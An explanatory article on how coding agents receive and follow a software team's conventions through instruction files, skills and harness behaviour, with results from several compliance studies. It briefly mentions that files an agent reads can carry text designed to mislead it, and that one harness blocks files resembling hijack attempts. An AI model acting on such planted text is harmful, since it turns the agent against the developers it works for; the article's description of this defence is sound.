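# Whether coding agents can adopt a team's conventions and keep to them across a codebase

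## What does it mean for a coding agent to adopt a team's conventions?

A coding agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language and changes a software project to meet it. It opens files, edits code, runs commands and checks the results, mostly without a person directing each step. Software teams have conventions, which are agreed ways of writing, arranging, testing and submitting code where other ways would also work. A new colleague learns these over weeks, largely through code review, in which someone reads a proposed change and objects to parts of it. Zarzycki notes in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) that an agent often starts a task without that experience. Whether it follows the team's conventions therefore depends on what text it reads and what it does with that text.

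### Agents, sessions and context windows

A coding agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model running in a loop toward a goal, with tools for acting on its surroundings. The agent's software sends the model a task description. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured request such as "open this file" or "run the tests". The software carries out the call, sometimes after asking the user for permission, adds the reply and the result to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model. The loop ends when a reply marks the task as finished. Earlier tools, starting with GitHub's Copilot in 2021, completed lines or blocks of code for a person typing in an editor. Agents that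 carry out entire tasks became an established product only in 2025.

Programmers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the tools and manages what text the model receives, as *How Claude Code works* explains for Anthropic's own agent. The model's context window is the text available to it at one moment. It holds the request, the files opened so far, command output, the model's earlier replies and any instructions the harness loaded at the start. A session is one continuous run of the agent.

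What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training set, and using the agent does not change them. If a developer types "we use the logger here, not print" on Monday, the correction enters only the context window. A new session on Tuesday starts with a fresh window, which won't include the correction unless it was also saved to a file that the harness loads. Claude Code can write such notes itself, but they are also text files that the harness places in the next session's window.

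The model may already know an old version of a well-known project, because its training data includes public code. The developers of Next.js, a popular web framework, evidently worry that this knowledge is out of date, since their development server adds a warning to a project's instructions that the framework may differ from what the model saw in training. The model also learns general habits from training, roughly those of the average public codebase. On a private team's project, it has only those habits until it is given some of the project's text. Robbes and colleagues cite an observational study of 19 developers using the agent in the Cursor editor, in which the main barrier was the agent's lack of tacit knowledge about the repository (the project's files and their change history).

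### In-context learning

A model with fixed weights can still change what it does in response to the text in its context window. This is usually called in-context learning, and it goes back to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave the model an instruction in plain language, some worked examples, or both, and then a new case to complete, without updating its weights. In one test, the model had to remove random symbols from a word. It did better when given a description of the task, and better still with more examples. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones did.

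A software project contains both instructions and examples. A convention written in a document reaches the model as an instruction. An unwritten convention, visible only in existing code or in the project's history, reaches it as a set of examples. For instance, forty files that all call the logger demonstrate the convention of using it.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns something new from its context or only recognizes a pattern from training. Four-space indentation is common in training data, so an instruction to use it only selects among habits the model already has. But if a rule concerns a module that exists only in one company's code, the model has to learn the content from the context. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate term, context learning, for this harder case. Its tasks depend on documents such as the laws of a fictional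 country or the manual of an invented programming language, and a model tested without the documents solved under 1% of the tasks. Most team conventions probably fall between these two cases, because the model has seen similar rules in training but not the team's specific details.

The size of the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, is less of an obstacle than it was. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for 10 to 100 short examples. Anthropic now lists windows of 200,000 and one million tokens for Claude Code, enough to hold a team's instructions and a good deal of its code.

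### Kinds of convention

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact description of a convention. It defines a norm as *n* = (*r*, *s*, *c*, *e*), where *r* is the required behavior, *s* the files it governs, *c* the condition that triggers it and *e* any exception. In the rule "For new tests, use pytest" (a common Python testing tool), *r* is using pytest, *s* is the test folder, *c* is adding a new test, and *e* is empty. An agent that rewrote every old test in pytest would follow *r* but ignore *c*, so adopting a convention includes leaving code alone where the convention does not apply.

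Conventions also differ in subject. The examples in the table come from public projects in *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), which collected the projects' instructions.

| Kind | Example | Where a breach shows |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Indent with four spaces | In the line itself |
| Naming | Classes in `CamelCase`, functions in `snake_case` | In the name, given what it names |
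| Architecture | Business logic belongs in `src/core`; background scripts only coordinate it | In how files depend on one another |
| Testing | Find page elements by their role, never by a styling selector | In the test code |
| Process | Begin commit messages with a set prefix such as `feat:` or `fix:`; add screenshots when the interface changes | Outside the code, in the record of the change |

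Breaches get roughly harder to detect automatically further down the table. A linter, a program that scans code for forbidden patterns without running it, can catch bad formatting and most bad names, but a process convention may leave no trace in the code. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a mistake to include rules a linter can enforce in an agent's instructions, because they can divert the model from architectural and domain rules.

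### Why passing tests is not enough

Take an invented project called Larder, a web service in Python with which a food bank tracks its stock. The team has three rules:

- Use the project's logger, not `print`.
- Only the storage layer may query the database.
- Every user-visible change gets a changelog entry.

The logger adds a time and a severity to each message and sends it where the people running the service will look. The storage layer is a folder of modules that contains every database query. The changelog is a text file that lists what is new in each release for users.

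A developer asks an agent for a page listing stock that expires within seven days. The agent writes a function that queries the database directly, keeps the items close to expiry, prints "found 2 items" and returns the list. The feature's test puts five items in a test database, two of them close to expiry, then requests the page and checks that it returns exactly those two. The test passes, and so do all the older ones.

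The agent has broken all three rules: it printed a message instead of logging it, put a query outside the storage layer, and left the new page out of the changelog. The tests don't check for any of these violations. Functional success, which means passing the tests that check whether the code does what the developer asked, is therefore complete, while adherence is zero out of three. The violations will cause problems later. An operator searching the logs for a fault will not find the message. When the team renames a column, they will update the storage layer but not the misplaced query, and the new page will fail. Users may never hear that the page exists.

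He and colleagues found the same thing in real code. They asked agents to extend Jinja, a Python library for filling in page templates. One agent, running the model Qwen 3.5 Flash, added an option to a grouping function, wrote tests for both versions of the function, and updated the documentation, including the note on which version had changed. All 171 functional checks passed. But the agent left out the changelog entry, which Jinja's contribution guide requires but the task description had not mentioned.

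Their other example is less clear-cut. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash gave Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, a way to process text in chunks. The existing code repairs one kind of malformed character before retrying, and a comment explains why. The new path skipped the repair and still passed its 18 checks. That omission is close to an ordinary bug, and a test could have caught it. Whether a lapse counts as a broken convention or a defect therefore depends on what the test writers thought to check. A team could even enforce an architectural convention automatically, with a test that fails whenever code outside the storage layer accesses the database.

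### Keeping to a convention

Persistence can mean three different things, and an agent may manage one of them without the others.

Adopting a convention can mean following it to the end of a session. An agent that uses Larder's logger in the first file it edits may not still use it in the thirtieth, hours later, when its context window holds thousands of lines of code and command output. In long sessions, the harness also replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary to free room, a process called compaction. The summary can omit a rule that someone only typed into the chat.

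Adopting a convention includes keeping to it from one session to the next. If a developer corrects the agent about `print` on Monday, the correction has to hold on Tuesday, and also for a colleague who runs her own agent on another computer. Since the model's weights stay the same, this depends on files the agent reads.

Adopting a team's conventions also means following them across all parts of a codebase. Larder has web pages, a script that imports suppliers' lists and a job that runs at night. If the import script is old and full of `print` calls, an agent working there is surrounded by code that breaks the rule. Some instructions also load only for certain folders.

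Within each of these, having a rule in view, acting on it and retaining it are distinct. A rule is in view if its text is in the context window when the agent writes a line the rule covers. The agent acts on the rule if that line complies, and retains it if the text is still in the window, or has been put back, when the rule next applies. Anthropic says that Claude Code treats a project's instructions as context rather than enforced settings, and does not promise strict compliance. In one repository that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues followed, the share of agent-written lines violating a four-space rule fell from 61% to 11% once the rule was in the instructions. A single repository is not enough to establish that the instructions caused this large drop.

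An agent can also comply with a rule that isn't in its context. It may call Larder's logger because the neighboring function does, or because its habits from training happen to match the team's. A compliant line is therefore weak evidence that the agent adopted the rule. Comparing the agent's code with and without the rule gives much stronger evidence. Similarly, an agent may write `print` either because the logger rule is no longer in its context or because it disregards the rule despite having it there, and restoring the text helps only in the first case.

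### Instruction files

Most teams that write down conventions for agents put them in an instruction file, a text file in the repository that tells agents how to work there. The common names are AGENTS.md, which many agents read, and CLAUDE.md, which is specific to Claude Code. These files spread in 2025 as agents did. By October 20 of that year, Robbes and colleagues could find roughly 110,000 files named CLAUDE.md on GitHub and 37,500 named AGENTS.md. Projects have since shifted toward AGENTS.md. In Zarzycki's data, 74% of new adopters between January and August 2025 started with CLAUDE.md, compared with 17% of new adopters since May 2026.

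How common the files are depends on which repositories are sampled. Zarzycki checked 22,854 popular and recently active repositories in October 2026 and found one or both files in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars (GitHub's measure of popularity). *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 repositories that had already received changes from agents, and counted a few more file formats. It found instruction files in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half. Between a third and a half of these projects therefore had no instruction file, which leaves an agent with only the code, the request and any other documents it opens.

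The fullest survey of what these instruction files contain is by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, who gathered 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories that use Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or GitHub Copilot. The median length ranged from about 336 words for Codex to 535 for Copilot, but individual files vary widely. One they describe has 21 lines, and another has 329 lines in 74 sections. Two people sorted the instructions in a sample of 332 files into 16 kinds. They agreed on about 80% of the labels, and a third person settled the rest. Testing appeared in 75.9% of the files, implementation details (which include code style) in 70.8%, architecture in 68.1%, the development process in 65.1%, and building and running the software in 63.0%. Security appeared in 14.8% and performance in 14.5%.

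These shares overstate how many projects spell out conventions. For example, a file gets the testing label even if it only gives the command for running the tests. Zarzycki used language models to split the files into single statements and found a rule about how to write tests in 48.2% of repositories. On average, only about half of a repository's statements were rules. The rest described the project or pointed to commands and documents. The models often sorted statements into different topics than a human reader did, so the topic figures are rough.

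Zarzycki also found that 74% of the statements directing the agent gave no reason. Without a reason, the agent has to work out for itself when a rule applies. For example, "Every user-visible change gets a changelog entry" does not make clear whether a page that loads twice as fast counts as a visible change. An explanation of why the team keeps a changelog would help the agent decide.

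## How do written conventions reach the model?

The harness loads some files into the context window at the start of a session, adds others when the agent works in particular folders, and leaves the rest for the agent to find. A written convention can therefore be in context for every edit or for almost none, depending on where the team writes it and which harness a developer uses.

Suppose that Larder keeps its pages in `web/`, its storage layer in `storage/`, its import script in `importer/` and its nightly job in `jobs/`.

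### Files loaded at the start

The most direct route is an instruction file in the repository's root folder. When a developer starts Claude Code there, the harness first loads any instructions her organization has set for everyone, then her personal ones, then the project's CLAUDE.md. Anthropic explains that the harness also loads any CLAUDE.md in the folders above the starting one, and that it joins these texts rather than replacing one with another. The combined text goes to the model as a user message, after the system prompt, which holds the harness maker's standing instructions.

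If Larder's logger rule is in the root file, the agent has it in context before opening any code, and the rule covers every folder. An exception is work the agent hands to a subagent, a separate run with its own context window. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in Explore and Plan subagents start without CLAUDE.md to keep their windows small. A plan for the new stock page could therefore put the database query in the wrong place before the main agent, which has the rules, writes anything.

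A root file can also import other files. If Larder's CLAUDE.md contains `@CONTRIBUTING.md`, Claude Code inserts the full text of the contribution guide at launch. Imported files can import further files, up to four steps deep. Importing keeps the files tidy but saves no room in the context window, because all the text still loads. If CLAUDE.md instead contains a sentence such as "see CONTRIBUTING.md for the changelog rule", the rule loads only if the agent decides to open the guide.

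Anthropic recommends keeping each instruction file under 200 lines, saying that longer files take up more of the context window and that the model follows them less closely. That limit is hard to keep in a large repository because each team adds its own instructions and every session loads all of them. The other methods load text only when it is likely to be relevant.

### Files for parts of the codebase

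Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md once the agent reads, writes or edits a file in that subfolder. This works well for rules about the code inside the folder, but Larder's storage rule is mostly about code outside `storage/`. If the team puts the rule in `storage/CLAUDE.md`, where it seems to belong, it won't reach an agent that adds a page in `web/` without opening a file in `storage/`, and that agent is the most likely to write a misplaced query.

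A path-scoped rule avoids the problem. It is a text file in `.claude/rules/` that begins with a list of path patterns, and the harness loads it when the agent touches a matching file. Larder's team could list `web/**`, `importer/**` and `jobs/**`, where the asterisks stand for everything in the folder. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) recommends a scoped rule over a subfolder's instruction file when an instruction applies to several parts of the codebase but not all.

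A scoped rule can still load too late. An agent that reads an existing page in `web/` before writing a new one gets the rule in time. But if its first action in the folder is to create a file, the tool call that triggers the rule already contains the new code, so the agent would have to go back and correct it.

Claude Code also truncates very long files that it loads on demand. With a context window of 200,000 tokens, it gives the model only the first 40,000 characters and an instruction to read the rest. Few teams will write that much, but a file that imports a long style guide might reach the limit.

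A developer can check whether a rule was in the model's context by running `/context all`, which lists the instruction files loaded at launch. When a subfolder's file loads later, its path appears in the terminal.

### Differences between harnesses

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses as of July 2026. The table combines its findings with Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code.

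| Harness | File names it looks for | Instruction files in subfolders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md | Loads them when the agent works on a file there |
| Codex CLI | AGENTS.md and AGENTS.override.md; a user can add other names | Joins the files between the project root and the starting folder |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md | Adds them to the output of the agent's tools |
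| Mistral Vibe | AGENTS.md | Loads them when the agent reads a file there |
| OpenCode | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or CONTEXT.md, whichever it finds first | Loads AGENTS.md when the agent reads a file there |
| Hermes | Its own HERMES.md, then AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules, whichever it finds first | Adds them to the output of the agent's tools |

These differences matter when colleagues use different agents. If Larder has only a CLAUDE.md, someone using Codex CLI or Gemini CLI with default settings starts without any of the three rules. Codex's treatment of subfolders is also narrower. It loads the file in `storage/` at the start of a session only if the session starts inside that folder, not in Larder's root.

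A shared AGENTS.md usually gets a team's written conventions to the model. By default, however, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the folder where it starts or any folder above it, and a private CLAUDE.local.md counts as a CLAUDE.md. If a developer creates a CLAUDE.local.md for her own notes, Claude Code stops reading the team's AGENTS.md on her computer, and her colleagues don't notice. She can fix this by changing a setting so that Claude Code reads both files, or by importing AGENTS.md into a CLAUDE.md.

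Some harnesses also withhold files from the model for security. Hermes scans each instruction file for text that resembles an attempt to hijack the model, and blocks the entire file if it finds any. Gemini CLI uses a project's files only if the user has marked the folder as trusted.

Harnesses also differ in what happens when two files disagree. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, writes that the official guidance gives precedence to the file closest to the code and lets explicit requests from the user override both files. But Codex only places the closer file later in the text, which Barbaste and colleagues describe as precedence by position. Claude Code also places it later, and Anthropic warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. If Larder's root file bans `print` and a file in `importer/`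 allows it, the model receives both instructions under either harness and has to work out which applies. Kearns advises teams with nested files to test the agents they actually use.

Which files an agent loads can change quickly. Mistral Vibe started loading subfolder files only in version 2.19, and older versions of Claude Code don't read AGENTS.md.

### How skills work

A skill suits longer procedures, such as the steps for publishing a release. It is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which has a name, a short description and a body of instructions. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support skills, and eight of those load only the names and descriptions at first.

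The agent sees these descriptions next to the developer's request. If one looks relevant, the agent loads the body with a tool call and may then open the other files in the folder. Anthropic estimates that each name and description takes about 100 tokens and a body takes under 5,000. A developer can also load a skill directly by typing its name, for example `/changelog`.

Larder's team might turn its changelog rule into a skill that explains the categories, the wording and where to add the entry. The developer who asks for a page of expiring stock won't mention the changelog, so the agent has to tell from the skill's description that it applies. "Maintains CHANGELOG.md" gives it little reason to think so. "Adds a changelog entry; use whenever a change affects what users see" is better, and follows Anthropic's advice to state both what a skill does and when to use it. *Skill Roulette* (Lee,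 Lulla and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of public GitHub repositories in which 26.4% of sampled skills had no description for an agent to select them by.

Even a good description may not reach the model. Claude Code limits the whole list to 1% of the context window, which is about 2,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window, or roughly 20 descriptions of typical length. When the list is too long, the harness keeps all the names but removes descriptions, starting with the skills the agent has used least, so a skill the agent often overlooks can lose the text that would have helped the agent notice it.

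With Claude Code running in Larder's root, the rules would be in view as follows.

| Where the team puts the rule | Agent adds a page in `web/` | Agent repairs the script in `importer/` | Agent changes a query in `storage/` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logger rule in the root file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Storage rule in `storage/CLAUDE.md` | Only if it also opens a file in `storage/` | Only if it also opens a file in `storage/` | Yes, after it opens the file |
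| Storage rule scoped to `web/`, `importer/` and `jobs/` | Yes, after it touches a file there | Yes, after it touches a file there | No, but the query is in the right place |
| Changelog rule in a skill | Only if it loads the skill | Only if it loads the skill | Only if it loads the skill |

### How often agents load skills and follow them

A skill can fail because the agent never loads the body, or because it loads the body but doesn't follow it. A better description may help with the first problem but can't help with the second.

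The best-known evidence that agents leave skills unopened is Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, from early 2026. It compared ways of giving an agent documentation for Next.js, which Vercel develops, on tasks that used features too new for the model's training data. The agent passed 53% of the tasks without documentation and the same share with the documentation in a skill, which it never loaded in 56% of cases. When Vercel added a line to AGENTS.md telling the agent to use the skill, the agent loaded it more than 95% of the time and passed 79%. It passed 100% when Vercel removed the skill and put an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md.

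The wording of the added line made a large difference. An instruction that the agent "MUST" use the skill led it to read the documentation first and then neglect the project. In one task it wrote the page correctly but missed a required change to a configuration file. It got both right when told to explore the project first and then load the skill.

This was a small test, and Vercel's post doesn't name the model. The reported pass rates all match fractions of 19, so there were probably 19 tasks, and the gap between 79% and 100% would be four tasks. The index also came with an instruction to prefer the documentation over what the model learned in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the text was placed. Vercel expected skills to win, which makes a design biased toward the index less likely. For a short rule such as Larder's logger rule, the result supports using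 the root file, because the agent doesn't have to look anything up.

In a smaller experiment, *mimeo* (2026) used skills built from the public writing of well-known computer scientists. Four of these skills were in Claude Code's usual skills folder, and the agent loaded one in 5 of 16 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 56%. In some of the other runs, it was reasonable not to load a skill, because a description of a scientist's research agenda doesn't look useful for a code review.

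In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately and on a much larger scale. They chose 79 real skills from more than 100,000 candidates and wrote 177 tasks for them, in software development and other fields such as data science and business operations. An agent began each task with the request, the working files and the skill's name, description and location. A hidden scoring sheet listed what the skill required and prohibited. The researchers compared the agent's recorded actions with this sheet, using fixed checks where possible and a language model as judge elsewhere.

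The table shows six of the eight models tested in both Claude Code and Codex. "Loaded" is the share of runs in which the agent opened the skill, and "followed" is the weighted share of the skill's required steps that the agent carried out in those runs.

| Model | Claude Code: loaded | Claude Code: followed | Codex: loaded | Codex: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 62.5% | 96.6% | 49.0% |
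| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 63.8% | 88.1% | 62.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83.3% | 59.2% | 86.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 44.6% | 59.0% | 68.4% | 30.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 63.8% | 70.6% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4% | 58.8% | 65.0% | 57.1% |

The strongest models nearly always loaded the skill, so their larger problem was following it. GLM-5.1 had more trouble loading it. In Claude Code, it loaded the skill in only a third of runs, but when it did, it followed the skill as well as Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.1 may have loaded the skill mainly on easier tasks, so the two models' rates of following it aren't fully comparable. Moving GLM-5.1 to Codex more than doubled how often it loaded the skill. How well a team's skills work therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a test in one harness is a poor guide to how they will work in another.

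Han and colleagues removed every requirement that a strong model met without seeing the skill, which helps explain why models that had the instructions in front of them scored only around 60%. The remaining steps were ones that go against a model's habits or that it could not guess. Agents would presumably score higher on a typical set of team conventions, many of which match what the model does anyway.

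Agents were also generally better at avoiding what a skill prohibited than at doing what it required. This held in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and harness when the agent had loaded the skill. If this carries over to Larder, "never use `print`" should be easier for agents to follow than "add a changelog entry".

### Whether skills improve the work

Loading and following a skill helps only if the skill is good. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) paired 98 public software engineering skills with real GitHub repositories, each fixed at one version, and measured how much each skill changed the results. A few skills raised performance, by up to 17.7 percentage points, because they supplied a procedure the agent would otherwise have left out. Others lowered it by up to 17.0 points, and in those cases the agent copied the skill's templates even where the task explicitly asked for something else.

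This is a particular risk for team conventions. A downloaded skill for Python web services might include sample code that queries the database directly from the page, and an agent in Larder could copy it despite the storage rule. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) likewise attributes some of the losses in that benchmark to conflicts between a skill and its project. Skills that a team writes for its own repository should conflict with it less often, although the benchmark did not test any such skills.

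*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a broader benchmark, compares agents working without skills, with skills that people selected, and with skills that models wrote. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most of the evidence comes from experiments that supply a well-chosen skill, whereas a working agent has to choose from whatever its users have installed. Such experiments probably overstate the benefit in daily use.

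An agent is more likely to miss a skill when a task requires several. Lee and colleagues calculate that if an agent has an independent 60% chance of loading each of four relevant skills, it loads all four only about 13% of the time. They have designed 20,400 trials to measure what makes agents load a skill, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in four harnesses. Both models are newer than those Han and colleagues tested, so the older figures may already understate how often agents load a skill.

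### What the makers promise

None of these routes guarantees compliance, as the makers acknowledge. Anthropic's description of CLAUDE.md as context also applies to scoped rules and skills. *Steering Claude Code* says that Claude will follow a prohibition most of the time, but may break it in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains text designed to mislead it. It gives no figure for how often Claude complies. Anthropic recommends permission settings or hooks for anything that must never happen. Hooks are commands that the harness runs at fixed points, regardless of what the model decides.

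AGENTS.md has no required sections or fixed structure, and Kearns likewise says its instructions should not replace access controls or automated checks.

Anthropic says that instructions in the system prompt have the strongest influence, and developers can add their own there when they start a session. These additions apply only to that launch, so they are a poor way to share conventions with a team. Adding more instructions this way also brings diminishing returns, especially if they contradict each other. For ordinary files, Anthropic's main advice is to write instructions specific enough that someone could check the result, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly".

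### What remains after compaction

When the harness compacts a long session, what happens to a rule depends on how it reached the model. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the root CLAUDE.md from disk and restores it in full, so Larder's logger rule returns word for word.

The storage rule does not survive compaction intact if it came from a subfolder's file or a scoped rule. Anthropic explains that such text becomes part of the conversation when it loads, so compaction summarizes it along with everything else. The full text reloads the next time the agent opens a matching file. Until then, the model has only what the summary kept, so it may lack the full rule if the agent's next step is to create a new page. Anthropic advises moving a rule to the root file if it must survive compaction.

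Claude Code restores the bodies of skills that the agent has loaded, but only the first 5,000 tokens of each and 25,000 tokens in total. It starts with the most recent, so five long skills can use up the total before it reaches a changelog skill that the agent loaded hours earlier. It therefore helps to put a skill's most important instructions near the top, since the harness cuts from the end.

Rules that a developer only typed into the chat are the most likely to be lost when the conversation is compressed, though harnesses differ here too. Claude Code relies on the summary to preserve them. Mistral Vibe restores the user's earlier messages alongside the summary, so a typed correction about `print` should survive. OpenCode keeps only the last two user-initiated exchanges word for word. Gemini CLI keeps the most recent 30% of the conversation but begins compressing when the context window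 is half full, so an early correction may be reduced to a summary long before the model runs out of room.

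## How often do agents follow the conventions a project has written down?

In the two largest studies so far, both from late 2026, agents followed written conventions in just under 60% of the cases checked. They got most language-style rules right without reading them, but broke most rules about describing a change or disclosing the use of AI. One study examined commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had already made in public projects, while the other gave agents new tasks and recorded everything they did.

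### Instructions checked against real commits

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from 268 repositories and matched each commit with the version of the instruction file in force at the time. They don't name the models behind the agents, but the models are probably from around 2025, because the instruction files come from the 2025 collection by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues.

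Most of the content in an instruction file is hard to check from a commit, and the researchers lost much of their material at each step.

| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidates that a language model extracted from the files | 14,902 |
| The file states the instruction explicitly | 10,324 |
| It also describes something an agent can do | 8,726 |
| Following it also leaves evidence in the files or the commit | 6,552 |
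| The researchers obtained a usable checking script | 4,123 |
| At least one commit touched a relevant type of file | 2,053 |

The rule "Run the linter before committing" drops out at the fourth row because, although it is clear and an agent can follow it, nothing in the commit shows whether the agent did. Larder's logger rule would stay in, because a `print` call is visible in the code. The final results cover only 13.8% of the original candidates, and they lean toward rules about code, tests and documentation.

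Writing thousands of checks by hand was impractical, so the researchers had a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, write them as scripts. For each instruction, the model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten test pairs, each with one invented commit that followed the instruction and one that broke it. A script qualified if it judged at least two pairs correctly and a second script got mostly the same pairs right. The researchers then ran each qualifying script on every commit that touched a relevant type of file, which gave 18,594 verdicts. For each instruction, they calculated the share of those commits that followed it.

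Compliance averaged 59.8% across instructions, but few individual instructions were close to that average. Agents followed 1,116 instructions (54.4%) in every relevant commit, 766 (37.3%) in none, and 171 (8.3%) in some. Voria and colleagues conclude that a team can learn little about the rest of its rules by checking a handful. If they are right, a team could work out which rules its agent never follows and enforce just those by other means.

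Among the three agents, Copilot averaged 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code remained when the researchers dropped instructions with little evidence, but it is small in statistical terms. Each agent worked in its own set of projects, so Copilot may have had easier instructions to follow.

### Could faulty checks explain the all-or-nothing split?

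Small samples explain some of the split. A quarter of the instructions (540) had only one relevant commit, so their result could only be 0% or 100%, and the median instruction had three. But even without those 540, 89% of instructions were followed in either every relevant commit or none. Among instructions with at least five relevant commits, the share was 86%. If agents had an independent 60% chance of following an instruction in each commit, only about 9% of instructions would show this pattern over five commits.

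The scripts are a more serious problem. One of the researchers checked 94 of them by hand and found that 67 (71.3%) tested what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example as the rule. If an instruction says to name test files after the module they test, "for example `test_stock.py`", a script with this fault fails every commit without a file of that exact name.

Other scripts are too lenient. 62.3% of the qualifying scripts mark the agent as compliant even when the commit contains nothing relevant. The researchers guarded against this by running scripts only on commits with the right type of file, but a commit that changes the wording of a button in a Python file could still count as following Larder's storage rule.

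Scripts that are too strict or too lenient tend to give the same verdict commit after commit, so both faults can produce an all-or-nothing result. If the hand-checked sample is representative, about 590 of the 2,053 scripts are wrong. Even if all of those gave an all-or-nothing result, 88% of the instructions with correct scripts would still be all or nothing. It is much less certain how many instructions agents always followed and how many they never followed. If all 590 wrong scripts were too strict, they could account for three-quarters of the "never" results. If all were too lenient, they could account for half of the "always" results. Voria and colleagues say they cannot tell how the two kinds of error balance out.

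Even a correct checking script can give misleading results, because it reads whole files and not just the lines the agent changed. Larder's old import script is full of `print` calls, so an agent that repairs a date calculation there fails the logger rule even if it adds no `print` calls, and so does the next agent to edit the file. In such cases, the result is "never" because of code that was already in the file.

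The researchers also did not compare these commits with ones made without the instruction, so the model may have kept to some of the rules that agents always followed anyway. The files do have some influence, because in an experiment the researchers cite, agents used tools far more often when an instruction file named those tools.

So agents probably consistently follow some rules and consistently break others. The 37.3% figure is a poor estimate of the share of rules they ignore, and it could be too high or too low.

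### Guidelines the agent has to look up

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, ran the agents themselves, so they had a full record of what each one read and did. Their benchmark, SWE-CC, uses the contribution guides and developer documentation of 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. Claude Opus 5 extracted 1,759 rules from these documents, then wrote a checking program for each of the 823 that were both mandatory and checkable.

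Each program first checks whether the rule applies to what the agent did, then whether the agent complied. Django, for instance, wants the first line of a commit message to be in the past tense and end with a period. The program finds each commit the agent made, then checks for the period and for a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular forms such as "made". The verb check agreed with a human reader on 99.6% of 3,661 commit messages the agents wrote.

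Two engineers reviewed 150 of the programs, and the researchers estimate from this that 87.2% of the full set are correct. Most of the engineers' disagreements concerned programs that apply a rule too broadly. The researchers also recalculated the results using only the 294 rules that a program can check exactly, such as a limit on line length, and no model's score changed by more than 4.7 points. These checks are therefore much more reliable than the scripts in the study of real commits.

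The rules are also specific to their projects. Only 12 of the 823 have a close match in another project, and some contradict each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message and Flask, a smaller web framework, prohibits one, so a model that follows the same practice in both projects will break one of the rules.

The agents worked on 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks. They had to fix each bug, commit the change and write a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each run in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. The prompt linked to the project's guidelines and told the agent to look at them before starting.

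Depending on the model and harness, the agents fixed between 74.6% and 94.4% of the bugs. Overall, they broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands followed the largest share of the rules, 63.8%, and GPT-5.6 Luna in mini-SWE-agent followed the smallest, 51.8%. About half of the violations in successful runs were in the agent's actions, not in the finished work. For example, an agent might commit a change without first running the tests, and a reviewer who saw only the final code would not know.

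One reason for the low scores is that in most runs the agent never read the rules. Agents tried to fetch the guidelines in only 28.9% of runs, though the prompt asked them to, and got any of the text in only 12.6% of runs. In the other attempts, the harness cut the page off or the agent mishandled it. Models varied widely. In OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Luna tried to fetch the guidelines in 75.6% of runs, but Kimi K2.5 tried in only 3.6%.

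In a second round, Dang and colleagues put all of a project's rules into one local file and told the agent to read it. Agents opened the file in 91.6% of runs, and the share of rules they followed rose by about 8.75 percentage points, to roughly 66%. The share of bugs they fixed hardly changed. The share of runs with the rules in context rose by about 79 percentage points, so if reading the rules helped equally in all of those runs, it increased the share of rules followed in each by perhaps 11 points.

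That is a modest gain, and agents still broke a third of the rules when they had the text. This may be partly because they struggle to identify which rules apply. Matplotlib's file holds 167 rules, while the average run across all projects involved about 23. With the file, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 15.8 points in mini-SWE-agent. Kimi K2.5 gained only 1.0 point there, and it opened the file in fewer than half of its runs.

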